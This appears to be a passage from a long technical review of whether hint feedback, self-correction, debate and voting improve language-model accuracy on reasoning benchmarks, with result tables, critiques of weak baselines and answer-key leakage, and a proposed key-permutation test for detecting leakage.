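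The lack of independence does carry over. Successive checks on one trace share most of their reasoning, so they tend to be wrong together. Hinted rounds share only the earlier answers, so their errors are probably less correlated than those of successive checks, but more correlated than those of independent samples.

### Agreement between models

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's replies, which act somewhat like hints, and answer again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies with a control in which each copy saw only its own previous reply for the same number of rounds. This comparison measures only the effect of seeing the other copies' replies, because the control also carried each copy's own answers forward. Debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more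 common, depending on the model, although it was slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers. Batra and colleagues estimated that three copies that debated for many rounds carried little more information than one independent opinion.

The risk is greatest when a debate ends as soon as all the agents agree. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which the agents disagreed at first. By round 3, the agents had all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 23.9%. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), consensus among copies of Qwen2.5-7B reached 90.1% by the third round, while the team's accuracy was 60.7%.

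Agreement between two answers is better evidence that they are correct when they come from methods that tend to make different errors. Saparkhan and colleagues have a model solve each problem once in words and once by writing a program, and stop if the results match. The solution in words might contain an arithmetic slip such as 53 − 35 = 8, while the program might divide where it should take a remainder. Such errors rarely lead to the same wrong number. Two samples were enough for 78.6% of the problems.

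In their calibration data for five models, at least 99.1% of matches between the two methods were "safe", meaning that the answer was right or that taking all 40 samples would also have given a wrong answer. This is not the same as 99% accuracy. Different models also tend to make different self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

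## Measured gains when no answer key is used

Copying, a stopping rule or real checking can each change a score without using the answer key. Only experiments can show whether hint feedback raises or lowers accuracy, and by how much.

### Progressive-Hint Prompting against its own baseline

Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4 with long worked solutions in the prompt, both with and without hint feedback. Their summary measures gains from the best earlier published scores rather than from the runs without hints, so this table gives both baselines, in percent.

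| Benchmark | Best earlier result | GPT-4, no hints | GPT-4, hints | Gain from hints | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 89.1 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 1.4 | 2.07 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 0.6 | 2.05 |
| AQuA | 76.4 | 77.5 | 79.9 | 2.4 | 2.29 |
| MATH | 50.3 | 50.36 | 53.90 | 3.54 | 2.85 |

On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, GPT-4 with hints beat the earlier record by 2.8 points, but it was already ahead by half that much without them. On MATH, GPT-4's score without hints was almost equal to the earlier record. On three easier sets of word problems, GPT-4 gained at most 0.3 points.

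The gains amount to about 8 of 1,319 questions on GSM8K, 6 of 254 on AQuA and 177 of 5,000 on MATH. Only the gain on MATH is clearly too large to be luck. Accuracy on MATH rose in all seven of its subjects, by between 2.2 points in prealgebra and 6.1 in number theory.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that hints work better with more powerful prompts and models. The evidence on prompts is fairly good. With text-davinci-003, hints changed average accuracy over six benchmarks by −0.07 points with the plain prompt, 0.63 with chain of thought and 2.15 with long worked solutions. The evidence on models is mixed, because stronger models make fewer errors for hints to correct. With long worked solutions, the gain on GSM8K shrank from 4.6 points for text-davinci-003 to 2.3 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.6 for GPT-4, but the number of errors fell by 12% to 14% for all three models.

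The merged prompt includes both sets of worked examples in every round. With text-davinci-003, it reached 70.2% on GSM8K, compared with 67.0% without hint feedback and 71.6% with the usual pair of prompts. Zheng and colleagues report only the merged run's final accuracy, so we can't tell how much of its gain comes from the hints. The gain came from the extra examples if the run's base answers already scored about 70%, and from the hints if they scored 67%.

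### Prompts that ask for faults

Huang and colleagues found losses instead of gains when they removed the answer key from their self-correction experiment, in which the model looks for problems in its answer and then answers again. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Benchmark | Base answers | After one correction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
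| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have abandoned about half of its right answers or more. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer may push it towards another option. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its base answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one. GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K questions was 8 lower than its starting score after one correction and 13 lower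 after two.

The two methods push the model in opposite directions. A hint implies that the earlier answer is roughly right, while a request to find problems implies that there are some. The request may therefore act like telling the model that a professor thinks the answer is *not* X, which lowered the probability of X in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Such pressure is harmful when most answers are right. At a base accuracy of 75.8%, it applies to right answers about three times as often as to wrong ones.

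The experiments also differ in decoding, since Zheng and colleagues used greedy decoding while Huang and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 lost accuracy at a temperature of 0. Huang and colleagues also tried three review prompts on these two models. On GSM8K, Llama-2 lost the least accuracy when asked to verify its answer and explain. Its accuracy fell to 58.0% after one correction, compared with 43.5% when the prompt asked for "any serious problems". But on CommonSenseQA, the verification prompt lowered Llama-2's accuracy to 24.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

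Gu, De and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, changing only the wording of the prompt. They gave reasoning models their previous solution, without the thinking behind it, and either "Please re-answer" or an instruction to find problems and improve the answer. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, "Please re-answer" did better. With the instruction to find problems, the Qwen3 models' accuracy sometimes fell over successive rounds. On programming problems, the two prompts did about equally well.

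The prompt's wording mattered even more in the experiment by Javaji and colleagues, where each new prompt contained the previous solution but not the original question. By round 12, Llama-3.1-8B was right on about 82% of the mathematics problems when asked for more detail on each step, but on only about 34% when told that the solution could be better and asked to improve it.

The multiple-choice format alone probably does not explain GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models refine their earlier answers for up to five rounds, using questions that exist in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The models rarely changed a multiple-choice answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their open-ended answers improved in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or got worse as the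 models changed more right answers to wrong ones.

### Multi-round Thinking on reasoning models

Tian and colleagues used the neutral request to re-answer and found small but consistent gains. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 79.7% to 82.0% on AIME 2024 in round 2. Across five models and four benchmarks, round 2 scored higher than round 1 in 19 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, went on for four rounds:

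| QwQ-32B | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 80.3 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (%) | 65.9 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems (%) | 63.0 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Average tokens per reply on AIME | 13,566 | 9,608 | 8,630 | 8,655 |

The gains are so consistent that luck is an unlikely explanation. Resampling alone can't explain them either, because the scores are averages over several samples. The gains could still come from the hint, the request to re-answer or the limit on reply length. Tian and colleagues report no run that repeats the request without the earlier answer, so their results do not separate the effect of the hint from that of the request.

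Each reply was limited to 32,768 tokens, and a reply that reaches the limit usually ends without an answer and counts as wrong. Replies in later rounds were much shorter, so fewer should have reached the limit. If 2% of QwQ-32B's AIME replies ran out of tokens in round 1, and the model answered nearly all of those questions correctly in round 2, that would account for the whole 1.8-point gain without the model having corrected any mistakes. Tian and colleagues do not report how many replies reached the limit. Cut-off replies are a less likely cause of the gain on LiveCodeBench, where replies in round 1 averaged only 4,473 tokens and accuracy still rose by 1.7 points.

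A pull towards the previous answer acts somewhat like a vote, which could also produce gains of this size. A comparison with an actual vote is therefore important, but Tian and colleagues don't report one. Their four AIME rounds used about 40,500 tokens per question, enough for a vote among three independent answers of the length seen in round 1.

### Spending the same budget on a vote

The experiments in which Zheng and colleagues combined hints with voting allow a rough comparison at a matched budget. A run took just over two rounds on average, so drawing 10 samples per round with hints costs about as much as a vote over 20 samples without them. These are the results for text-davinci-003 on GSM8K:

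| Prompt | Samples with hints | Accuracy (%) | Samples without hints | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 12.7 | 66.3 | 10 | 65.5 |
| Chain of thought | 22.1 | 67.5 | 20 | 68.0 |
| Chain of thought | 42.3 | 68.6 | 40 | 67.3 |
| Long worked solutions | 12.7 | 76.9 | 10 | 76.4 |
| Long worked solutions | 21.5 | 78.2 | 20 | 77.7 |
| Long worked solutions | 40.8 | 78.6 | 40 | 78.1 |

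Hints score 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than the plain vote in five of the six rows, but they used 2% to 27% more samples. When scores are averaged over all six benchmarks, the same comparisons range from a 0.9-point lead for the vote to a 0.6-point lead for hints, with a mean difference of 0.1 points. Zheng and colleagues present the fifth row as a saving in samples, because 21.5 samples with hints slightly beat the 78.1% that a plain vote reached with 40. But a plain vote reached 77.7% with 20 samples, so most of the saving was available without hints.

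Comparing methods by number of samples also favours hint feedback, because it ignores the tokens in the prompt. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang and colleagues count tokens in both prompts and replies. Independent samples can share one reading of the prompt, but each hinted round needs a new prompt with its own worked examples and a longer list of answers. They compared four strategies on five benchmarks using GPT-3.5 with equal token counts, and Progressive-Hint Prompting did worst. Voting over ordinary chain-of-thought answers did best on most of the benchmarks. They report these results only as curves, with 100 questions per benchmark, so the evidence supports the ranking better than the size of any gap.

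Multi-agent debate does no better at a matched budget. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each GSM8K question for two rounds.

| Responses per question | Debate (%) | Vote over independent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate and independent voting both beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%. But going from three responses to nine added only 0.5 points in the debate, compared with 5.7 points in the independent vote. A likely reason is that answers become less varied with each round of debate, as Wang and colleagues found in their own experiment.

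### Hint Marginalization

Some ways of using hints are more accurate than a vote. In Hint Marginalization, the model first answers a question several times. Each distinct answer then becomes a hint in a separate prompt, and the new answers count in proportion to how common their hint was. *Hint Marginalization for Improved Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Pal, Chételat and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the correct answer is 18. In the first round, 16 and 18 each get a quarter of the answers and 17 gets half, so a vote would choose 17.

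The model then answers three times with each hint. With the hint 17, one of the three new answers is 18. With the hint 18, all three are, and with the hint 16, none are. The new share of 18 is

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/12

or about 42%, which makes it the most common answer.

Pal and colleagues explain why this should work with a question that has two possible answers. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time without a hint, 80% of the time with the right hint, and 40% of the time with the wrong one. Its chance of being right after a hinted round is then

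0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56%

In this example, the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time with or without the wrong hint, but the right hint multiplies the odds of the right answer by 6. If the wrong hint also multiplied the odds of its answer by 6, the model would give the wrong answer 90% of the time after seeing it. Overall accuracy would then be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38%, slightly below the 40% without hints. The improvement therefore depends on right hints raising the odds of their answers more than wrong hints do, which might happen if the model checks the hints.

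Pal and colleagues tested the method on six sets of arithmetic problems with three OpenAI models, allowing about 40 calls per question for each method that uses sampling. Hint Marginalization beat a plain vote in 15 of 18 comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. Progressive-Hint Prompting combined with a vote did much worse, with 4 wins, 4 ties and 10 losses against the plain vote. GSM8K was one of its better benchmarks:

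| Method, accuracy on GSM8K (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no hints | 78.2 | 86.4 | 91.5 |
| One Progressive-Hint run | 83.2 | 91.4 | 93.2 |
| Plain vote | 83.2 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Progressive hints with a vote | 85.2 | 91.1 | 93.4 |
| Hint Marginalization | 87.5 | 94.6 | 94.3 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, a single Progressive-Hint run beat a vote over 40 samples by 2.9 points, even though it usually needs only a few calls. This favours hints, but the unhinted baseline of 86.4% looks low. Huang and colleagues measured 91.5% for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 GSM8K questions, and Zheng and colleagues measured 94.9% for the earlier GPT-4 with longer worked solutions. A weak first prompt may therefore explain part of the gain. Hint Marginalization beat the plain vote by 6.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo, but by only 0.7 with GPT-4o-mini, which had a stronger baseline. None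 of the three models is current.

### Matched budgets on reasoning models

Gu and colleagues compared successive and independent solutions on newer models, including Qwen3, smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sampled 64 independent solutions to each AIME 2025 problem and took votes over smaller random selections. For the successive solutions, they ran eight rounds in sequence and repeated the sequence eight times. Both methods improved with more solutions, but voting over independent solutions did better for the same number of solutions, especially with the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Hint feedback can therefore improve on a single answer, as it did for Tian and colleagues, and still be a poor use of the extra model calls.

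The independent solutions stayed ahead when Gu and colleagues also took a vote over the successive solutions, so voting alone does not explain the gap. They also stayed ahead when the answer key was used to pick the best solution from each set, so they must have included a right answer to more of the problems. Prompt length does not explain the gap either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the LiveCodeBench problems in a single attempt and 63.2% after the researchers added about 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt.

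The researchers conclude that models explore too little from one solution to the next. When the prompt contained all the earlier solutions, Gemini's thinking on LiveCodeBench shrank to an average of under 2,000 tokens in the later rounds. Models sometimes repeated a solution almost word for word. On one AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in rounds 7 and 8, based on the same mistaken assumption about sums of cubes.

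This comparison is somewhat unfair to hint feedback. It matches the number of solutions, but later rounds are shorter and so use less compute. Gu and colleagues also put whole solutions in the prompt, which gives a model more to copy than the final answer alone, which Tian and colleagues used.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, matched the number of tokens instead and found the opposite. They gave five open-weight models 3, 6 or 9 attempts at problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The attempts were either independent or successive, with the model able to see its earlier reasoning only in the latter. Successive attempts were more accurate in 43 of the 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

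A limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably explains much of this difference. QwQ-32B used more than three times that many on an average AIME problem. An independent attempt that reaches the limit produces no answer, whereas a successive attempt can continue the unfinished work, so six successive attempts are more like one long attempt of 24,576 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 56.7% on AIME 2025 with nine independent attempts under this limit. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.7% for the same model on the same problems with a vote over 64 independent attempts. The larger vote alone is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap, though other settings may also have differed.

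Sharma and Chopra's two main tables are also inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-20B with six successive attempts on AIME 2025, one gives an accuracy of 60.0%, while the other gives at most 50.0% under any of seven voting rules. Even without this discrepancy, the result would be weak evidence about hint feedback, where the model sees only its earlier answer and so cannot continue unfinished reasoning.

### Test-time Recursive Thinking

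Zhuang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for dependent rounds. In their method, the model writes one or more solutions, chooses the best so far, and compares the others with it. It keeps a running list of what to avoid and uses it to plan its next attempts. For mathematics, the next prompt also includes a reference solution, with a warning that it may be wrong. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the researchers compared a vote across 64 rounds of one solution each with a vote across 64 independent solutions.

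| Model | 64 independent solutions (%) | 64 dependent rounds, three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 | 100, 96.7, 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 100, 100, 96.7 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best runs beat the baseline by one problem for GPT-OSS-120B and two for Qwen3-235B. One GPT-OSS-120B run only matched the baseline, although Zhuang and colleagues write that all the runs beat it. They call the mathematics results preliminary because the problem set is small. The baselines were also so high that no method could have gained more than two problems.

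The Test-time Recursive Thinking paper also tested a procedure closer to hint feedback. This procedure adds earlier answers to the prompt without extracting lessons from them. Accuracy stayed near the baseline when the context was limited to 32,000 tokens, and levelled off at about 93% when the models could use their full context. The advantage of Test-time Recursive Thinking therefore seems to come from the recorded lessons and planning, which Progressive-Hint Prompting and Multi-round Thinking lack.

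The gains were larger on 203 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Over eight rounds of two programs each, OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 63.5% to 73.9% and o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. Recursive self-aggregation, a method that repeatedly merges earlier solutions, reached 70.4% with o4-mini and 69.7% with o3, using the same number of rounds and programs per round.

Most of the improvement came from running the programs on tests that the models had written. For o4-mini, planning and the list of lessons added 3.0 points, and the tests added 7.4. For o3, they added 4.5 and 10.3 points. A user could run such tests too, so using them is not answer leakage, but they give the model the results of running code, which hint feedback does not.

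Generating the 16 programs per problem took 8 extra calls for reflection, so the method used more model calls than sampling 16 independent programs would. With equal numbers of programs, the share of problems with at least one correct program was 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the method than with independent sampling. That measure uses the answer key to identify the correct program. A fairer test would have the models choose among 16 independent programs using the same kind of self-written tests, but Zhuang and colleagues do not report one.

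Gu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 167 problems from an earlier version of LiveCodeBench. They chose among independent programs using the tests published with each problem and additional tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the successive runs, models either simply answered again or received the error messages from the published tests. Independent programs did better in both cases. Successive runs caught up for two of the three models, but only when the error messages also came from the hidden tests used for scoring, which is answer leakage.

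## A large gain that the hints do not explain

Most gains from hint feedback without an answer key are a few percentage points. Yang and colleagues report a far larger one for H-GIVR, their 2026 method for questions about images. With Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, rose from 38.08% to 78.90%. The published procedure does not use the answer key, so there is no sign of answer leakage. But the paper's tables suggest that the hints produced only a small part of the gain.

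### How H-GIVR works

In H-GIVR, the model first describes the image. The prompt for round 1 contains the image, the question, the options and this description, and ends with an instruction to "strictly output the answer" in a fixed format. From round 2 onwards, the prompt also lists all the earlier answers, with an instruction to repeat one if the model thinks that answer is correct and otherwise to give a new one. If no answer has been repeated by the end of round 2, the model looks at the image again and writes a second description, which is added to the prompt. This happens every two rounds until an answer recurs.

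H-GIVR retries after an output of "None", but the published pseudocode omits this rule. A literal implementation would add "None" to the list of answers and end the run at the second "None".

The reported average of 2.57 calls per ScienceQA question cannot include the image descriptions, since every question needs at least three calls, one for a description and two for answers. This affects the paper's claim that H-GIVR needs fewer calls than self-consistency voting. On VQAv2, a set of open-ended questions about images, Yang and colleagues report 3.58 calls for H-GIVR and 5 for self-consistency. But the pseudocode requires at least one description for every two answers, so H-GIVR's true average is probably about 5.4 calls or more.

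### Baselines at the level of chance

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra et al., 2022), which introduced ScienceQA, reports that random guessing scores 39.83%. The rate is high because 52% of the questions have only two options. Llama's single-call score of 38.08% is slightly worse than guessing.

Other researchers have measured much higher single-call scores for the same models. The last column below gives their scores, taken from *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) for Llama and Qwen and from *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) for Gemma.

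| Model | Single call, H-GIVR paper (%) | With H-GIVR (%) | Single call, other papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-Vision 11B | 38.08 | 78.90 | 83.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 40.16 | 85.12 | 88.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.16 | 86.14 | 82.2 |

For two of the three models, an ordinary single call in another paper beats the full H-GIVR procedure.

The comparison is not exact, because the scores in the last column appear to cover only the 2,017 test questions with an image, while Yang and colleagues seem to have used the full test set of 4,241. Every ScienceQA accuracy in their main results table corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 4,241, which is true of only about 42% of two-decimal percentages. But the different questions cannot explain the low baselines. A score of 83.99% on the image questions means about 1,694 right answers. Even if Llama got every other question wrong,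 it would score 39.9% on the full set, and its reported baseline is lower than that.

Qwen and Gemma also have identical baselines, which is odd because they come from different companies. Both score 40.16% when asked directly and 40.75% when the prompt adds "Let's think step by step". Two independent guessers would get the same number of these questions right about once in 110 attempts, and twice in a row about once in 12,000. A shared cause is more likely. The scoring program may have used the same guesses whenever it could not read an answer, or someone may have copied figures from one row of the table to another.

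The most plausible explanation for the low baselines is that the scoring program could not read many of the replies, but this is an inference. Yang and colleagues do not show the baseline prompt. The H-GIVR prompts they do show list the options without letters, yet the recorded answers are letters. For example, one question asks what a path is made of, with the options plastic and brick. A model that replied "brick" would be right, but a program looking for the letter B could miss it.

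Formatting problems of this kind have caused large drops in accuracy before. On ScienceQA itself, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 73.6% when it answered before explaining, and as little as 51.5% when it explained first. They attribute the drop mainly to replies that ended before reaching an answer. *Mimicking or Reasoning* gives an example of a correct answer marked wrong because it had two words instead of one. In that paper, on the open-ended questions of OK-VQA, Llama scored 20.05% without worked examples and 44.03% with eight. Yang and colleagues' baseline for Llama on OK-VQA is higher, at 28.74%, so not all of their baselines are unusually low.

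Alternatively, the baseline program may have failed on the 2,224 questions without an image and counted them all as wrong. If the three models matched the other papers' accuracies on the remaining questions, they would then score 39.9%, 42.3% and 39.1% overall, close to what Yang and colleagues report. But missing images cannot explain the similar gap on A-OKVQA, where every question has an image. The baselines there are 38.34% for Llama and 42.97% for Qwen, compared with 84.02% and 88.56% in *Mimicking or Reasoning*.

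The raw baseline replies would show whether this explanation is right. If most of the wrong ones are unreadable, or contain the right answer in another form, the baseline is broken. If they clearly name the wrong option, the explanation is false. Without the raw replies, anyone could test it by repeating the single call with H-GIVR's format instruction. Saxena and colleagues asked for just the letter of the correct option, and fewer than 0.05% of the ScienceQA replies in their study were too unclear for simple rules to score.

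### Most of the gain without hints

Yang and colleagues also tested the two main parts of H-GIVR separately, using Qwen:

| What the procedure includes | ScienceQA (%) | Average of five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 40.16 | 40.05 |
| Image description only | 82.79 | 70.93 |
| Answer feedback only | 83.28 | 72.11 |
| Both | 85.12 | 72.76 |

Image description alone, with no earlier answers in the prompt, produces 42.63 of the 44.96 points gained on ScienceQA, or 95%. Adding answer feedback to the description raises accuracy by another 2.33 points there and 1.83 on average. The 2.33 points amount to 99 questions, which is probably too many to be due to chance, but they could come from the extra calls or the stopping rule as well as from the hints.

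Each of the two parts adds about 43 points by itself, but together they add only 45, so they must mostly correct the same questions. Yang and colleagues conclude instead that the parts complement each other. Describing a picture and reconsidering old answers are very different kinds of help, so such a large overlap would be surprising unless both runs also included something that the baseline lacked, such as the format instruction or a second try after an unreadable reply.

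The description is also unlikely to have caused such a large gain, because more than half of the questions have no image. On the full test set, the description-only run got about 1,808 more questions right than the baseline. If the baseline was right on 40% of the image questions, a perfect score on them would add only about 1,209 right answers, and at least about 600 would have to come from questions without an image.

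The gains also shrink when the baseline is better. Worked examples in the prompt, which show the expected answer format, raised Qwen's score without H-GIVR to 73.83% on ScienceQA. H-GIVR then added 11.10 points, compared with 44.96 without the examples. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in images, Gemma started at 56.38% and fell to 55.76% with H-GIVR. Qwen started at 35.10% on the same benchmark and rose to 68.18%, well below the 85.39% that *Mimicking or Reasoning* reports for a single call. On A-OKVQA, however, Qwen's baseline was slightly lower with worked examples than without them.

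### Retries after an unreadable answer

When an output was "None", the model may have written this word, but a Python program also returns "None" when a search finds nothing. If the program produced it, H-GIVR was asking again whenever its program could not find an answer in the reply.

Such retries alone could produce a gain of the size reported for H-GIVR. In an invented example, each of a model's replies has an independent 50% chance of being readable, and 85% of the readable replies are right. With one call per question, accuracy is 42.5%. If the program calls the model up to ten times and takes the first readable reply, accuracy rises to 84.9%, although the model is no better at answering the questions.

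The paper's self-consistency results may have a similar cause. A vote over five samples raised Qwen's accuracy on ScienceQA from 40.16% to 74.70%. On questions with two options, a majority vote of five can raise average accuracy by at most a fifth of its starting value, so ordinary voting is unlikely to explain the increase. Leaving unreadable replies out of the vote could explain it, and so could a better prompt.

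Retries of this kind need no answer key, because a user can see that a reply contains no answer and ask again. The resulting accuracy is therefore real, but the baseline should get the same retries before anyone attributes the difference to hints.

### Feeding back only wrong answers

Yang and colleagues also tested a condition called "False", in which the prompt contains only incorrect earlier answers. It scored 83.33%, compared with 78.90% for H-GIVR and 38.08% for a single call. The H-GIVR and single-call figures match Llama's results on ScienceQA, so the 83.33% presumably comes from the same model and benchmark. Yang and colleagues conclude that wrong answers do not mislead the model and can even help it reach the right one.

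Choosing only wrong answers requires the answer key, so this condition involves answer leakage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a user usually could not tell which answers are wrong, and they present the condition mainly as a way to validate the method. They do not explain where the wrong answers came from, how many each prompt contained, or what happened when the model was right in round 1. If a right answer ended the run, the condition also included oracle stopping.

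On a two-option question, anyone who knows that a listed answer is wrong can tell which answer is right. A guesser who knew that the listed answers were wrong, and saw one per question, would score about 72% on ScienceQA without knowing any science. H-GIVR's usual prompt says that the list may include a correct answer, so if the "False" condition used the same wording, the model may not have worked out that the listed answers were all wrong.

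The score of 83.33% is also weak evidence that wrong hints are harmless. The natural comparison is the same prompt with an empty list, but the tests of H-GIVR's separate parts cover only Qwen. If Llama would get about 80% in a properly scored single call, the wrong answers may have helped slightly, had no effect, or done some harm that oracle stopping hid. Guo and colleagues measured a strong pull from hints, so wrong hints are unlikely to be harmless in general.

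### When the first prompt is too weak

A weak first prompt also explains the gain that Huang and colleagues re-examined on CommonGen-Hard, which requires writing text that contains a given set of words. The original first prompt did not clearly state that all 20 to 30 words were required, while the later prompts asked the model to find any missing words and add them.

Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that includes "ALL" of the words. A single call with the revised prompt scored 81.8, higher than self-correction scored with either the original or the revised prompt. They recommend putting as much effort into the first prompt as into the correction prompts.

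The cause is clear in this case because they ran the improved first prompt and measured the difference. Yang and colleagues report no result for a single call with H-GIVR's format instruction and retries, so the cause of their low baselines remains uncertain. In both cases, though, the later rounds could fix problems unrelated to reasoning, because they gave the model another chance to follow the instructions and to answer in a form that the scoring program can read. Recovering from a fault in the first prompt or the program can then look like self-correction, and a worse fault makes the apparent gain larger. A near-chance baseline from a model that scores above 80% elsewhere is a strong sign of such a fault. A fair baseline needs the same instructions, scoring program and retries as the full procedure. The closest comparison available for Qwen is the run with image descriptions but no answer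 feedback. By that comparison, the hints explain at most 2.33 points of the 44.96-point gain on ScienceQA.

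## How to test for leakage and report the result

Someone evaluating a hint-feedback procedure should check whether the answer key influenced the run before asking what caused a gain or whether luck could explain it. A score that depends on the key is weak evidence of the accuracy a user would get.

### Tracing the key through the code

Benchmark files often store each question with its correct answer, so a program that loads the questions may also load the answers. The evaluator should find every line that reads the answer field and trace how the program uses the value. Only the final scoring should need it. The answer is leaking if the program also uses it to build prompts, end the rounds or decide which questions get another attempt.

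The scoring program should extract and save the model's final answer before it reads the answer key. If it instead searches the whole reply for the correct answer, it can mark a wrong answer as correct, because a Progressive-Hint reply opens by repeating the hints. In round 5 of the relay-race problem, for example, the reply would contain the correct answer, 2, whatever the model concluded.

Using the answers to other questions to write hints is harmless. *KACE* (2026) describes a system that gives a model short notes on how to solve certain kinds of problem. The prompt used to write the notes includes the correct answers to training problems but nothing from the test problems.

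The safest design is to run the procedure on a file of questions without answers, save everything it produces, and score the results with a separate program. If the same code generates and scores the answers, the evaluator needs to test it for leakage.

### The key-permutation test

The test overwrites the key and checks whether anything but the score changes:

1. Run the procedure with the real key. Save every prompt and reply, the round in which each run stopped, and each final answer.
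2. Shuffle the key so that each question has another question's answer.
3. Run the procedure again with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws.
4. Compare the two sets of records. If any prompt, reply, stopping point or final answer differs because of the new key, the key is leaking.

On the relay-race problem, oracle stopping would end the run in round 4 with the real key. With a shuffled key, the run would end in round 1 if the key listed −2 and continue past round 4 if it listed 17. Repetition stopping gives the same five rounds whichever key is used.

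The kind of difference between the runs helps locate the leak. If a prompt changes, the answer key has influenced what went into it. If the prompts match but one run is longer, the stopping rule uses the key. If the whole transcript matches but the final answer differs, the leak is in how the program selects that answer.

Shuffling works poorly on multiple-choice questions. With four options, about a quarter of the questions would keep the same correct letter, and with two options about half would. The evaluator should instead give every question a different valid option.

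Testing with a shuffled key can also fail to detect oracle stopping. If the procedure allows only two rounds and the base answer is wrong under both keys, the run takes two rounds either way. A more sensitive test sets each entry in the key to the model's own base answer. Oracle stopping would then end every run in round 1.

### Why fixed seeds are not enough

Two runs can differ even when nobody has changed anything. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. Qwen3-8B received the same prompt alone and in a batch of eight identical prompts, and the two replies diverged at the 58th token. Three other batches gave the same reply as the prompt alone.

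*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains the cause. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one ranks first. The effect is common in long replies. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of a reasoning model's greedy replies to MATH-500 problems diverged between hardware and batch configurations at a common 16-bit precision, compared with 2.2% at 32-bit precision.

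Users of a hosted model usually can't control any of this, but they can solve the problem by saving the replies. In the first run, the program stores each reply under the question, the exact prompt and the call number. In the second run, it returns the stored reply whenever the same request comes up. If nothing else in the program is random, a procedure that never uses the answer key will find every reply it needs in the store, and a request missing from the store is evidence of a leak. The test is then exact, and it costs almost nothing because a procedure without a leak makes no new calls to the model in the second run.

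### What the test does not detect

Answer carry-over correctly passes the test because the hints come from the model's own answers and stay the same when the answer key changes.

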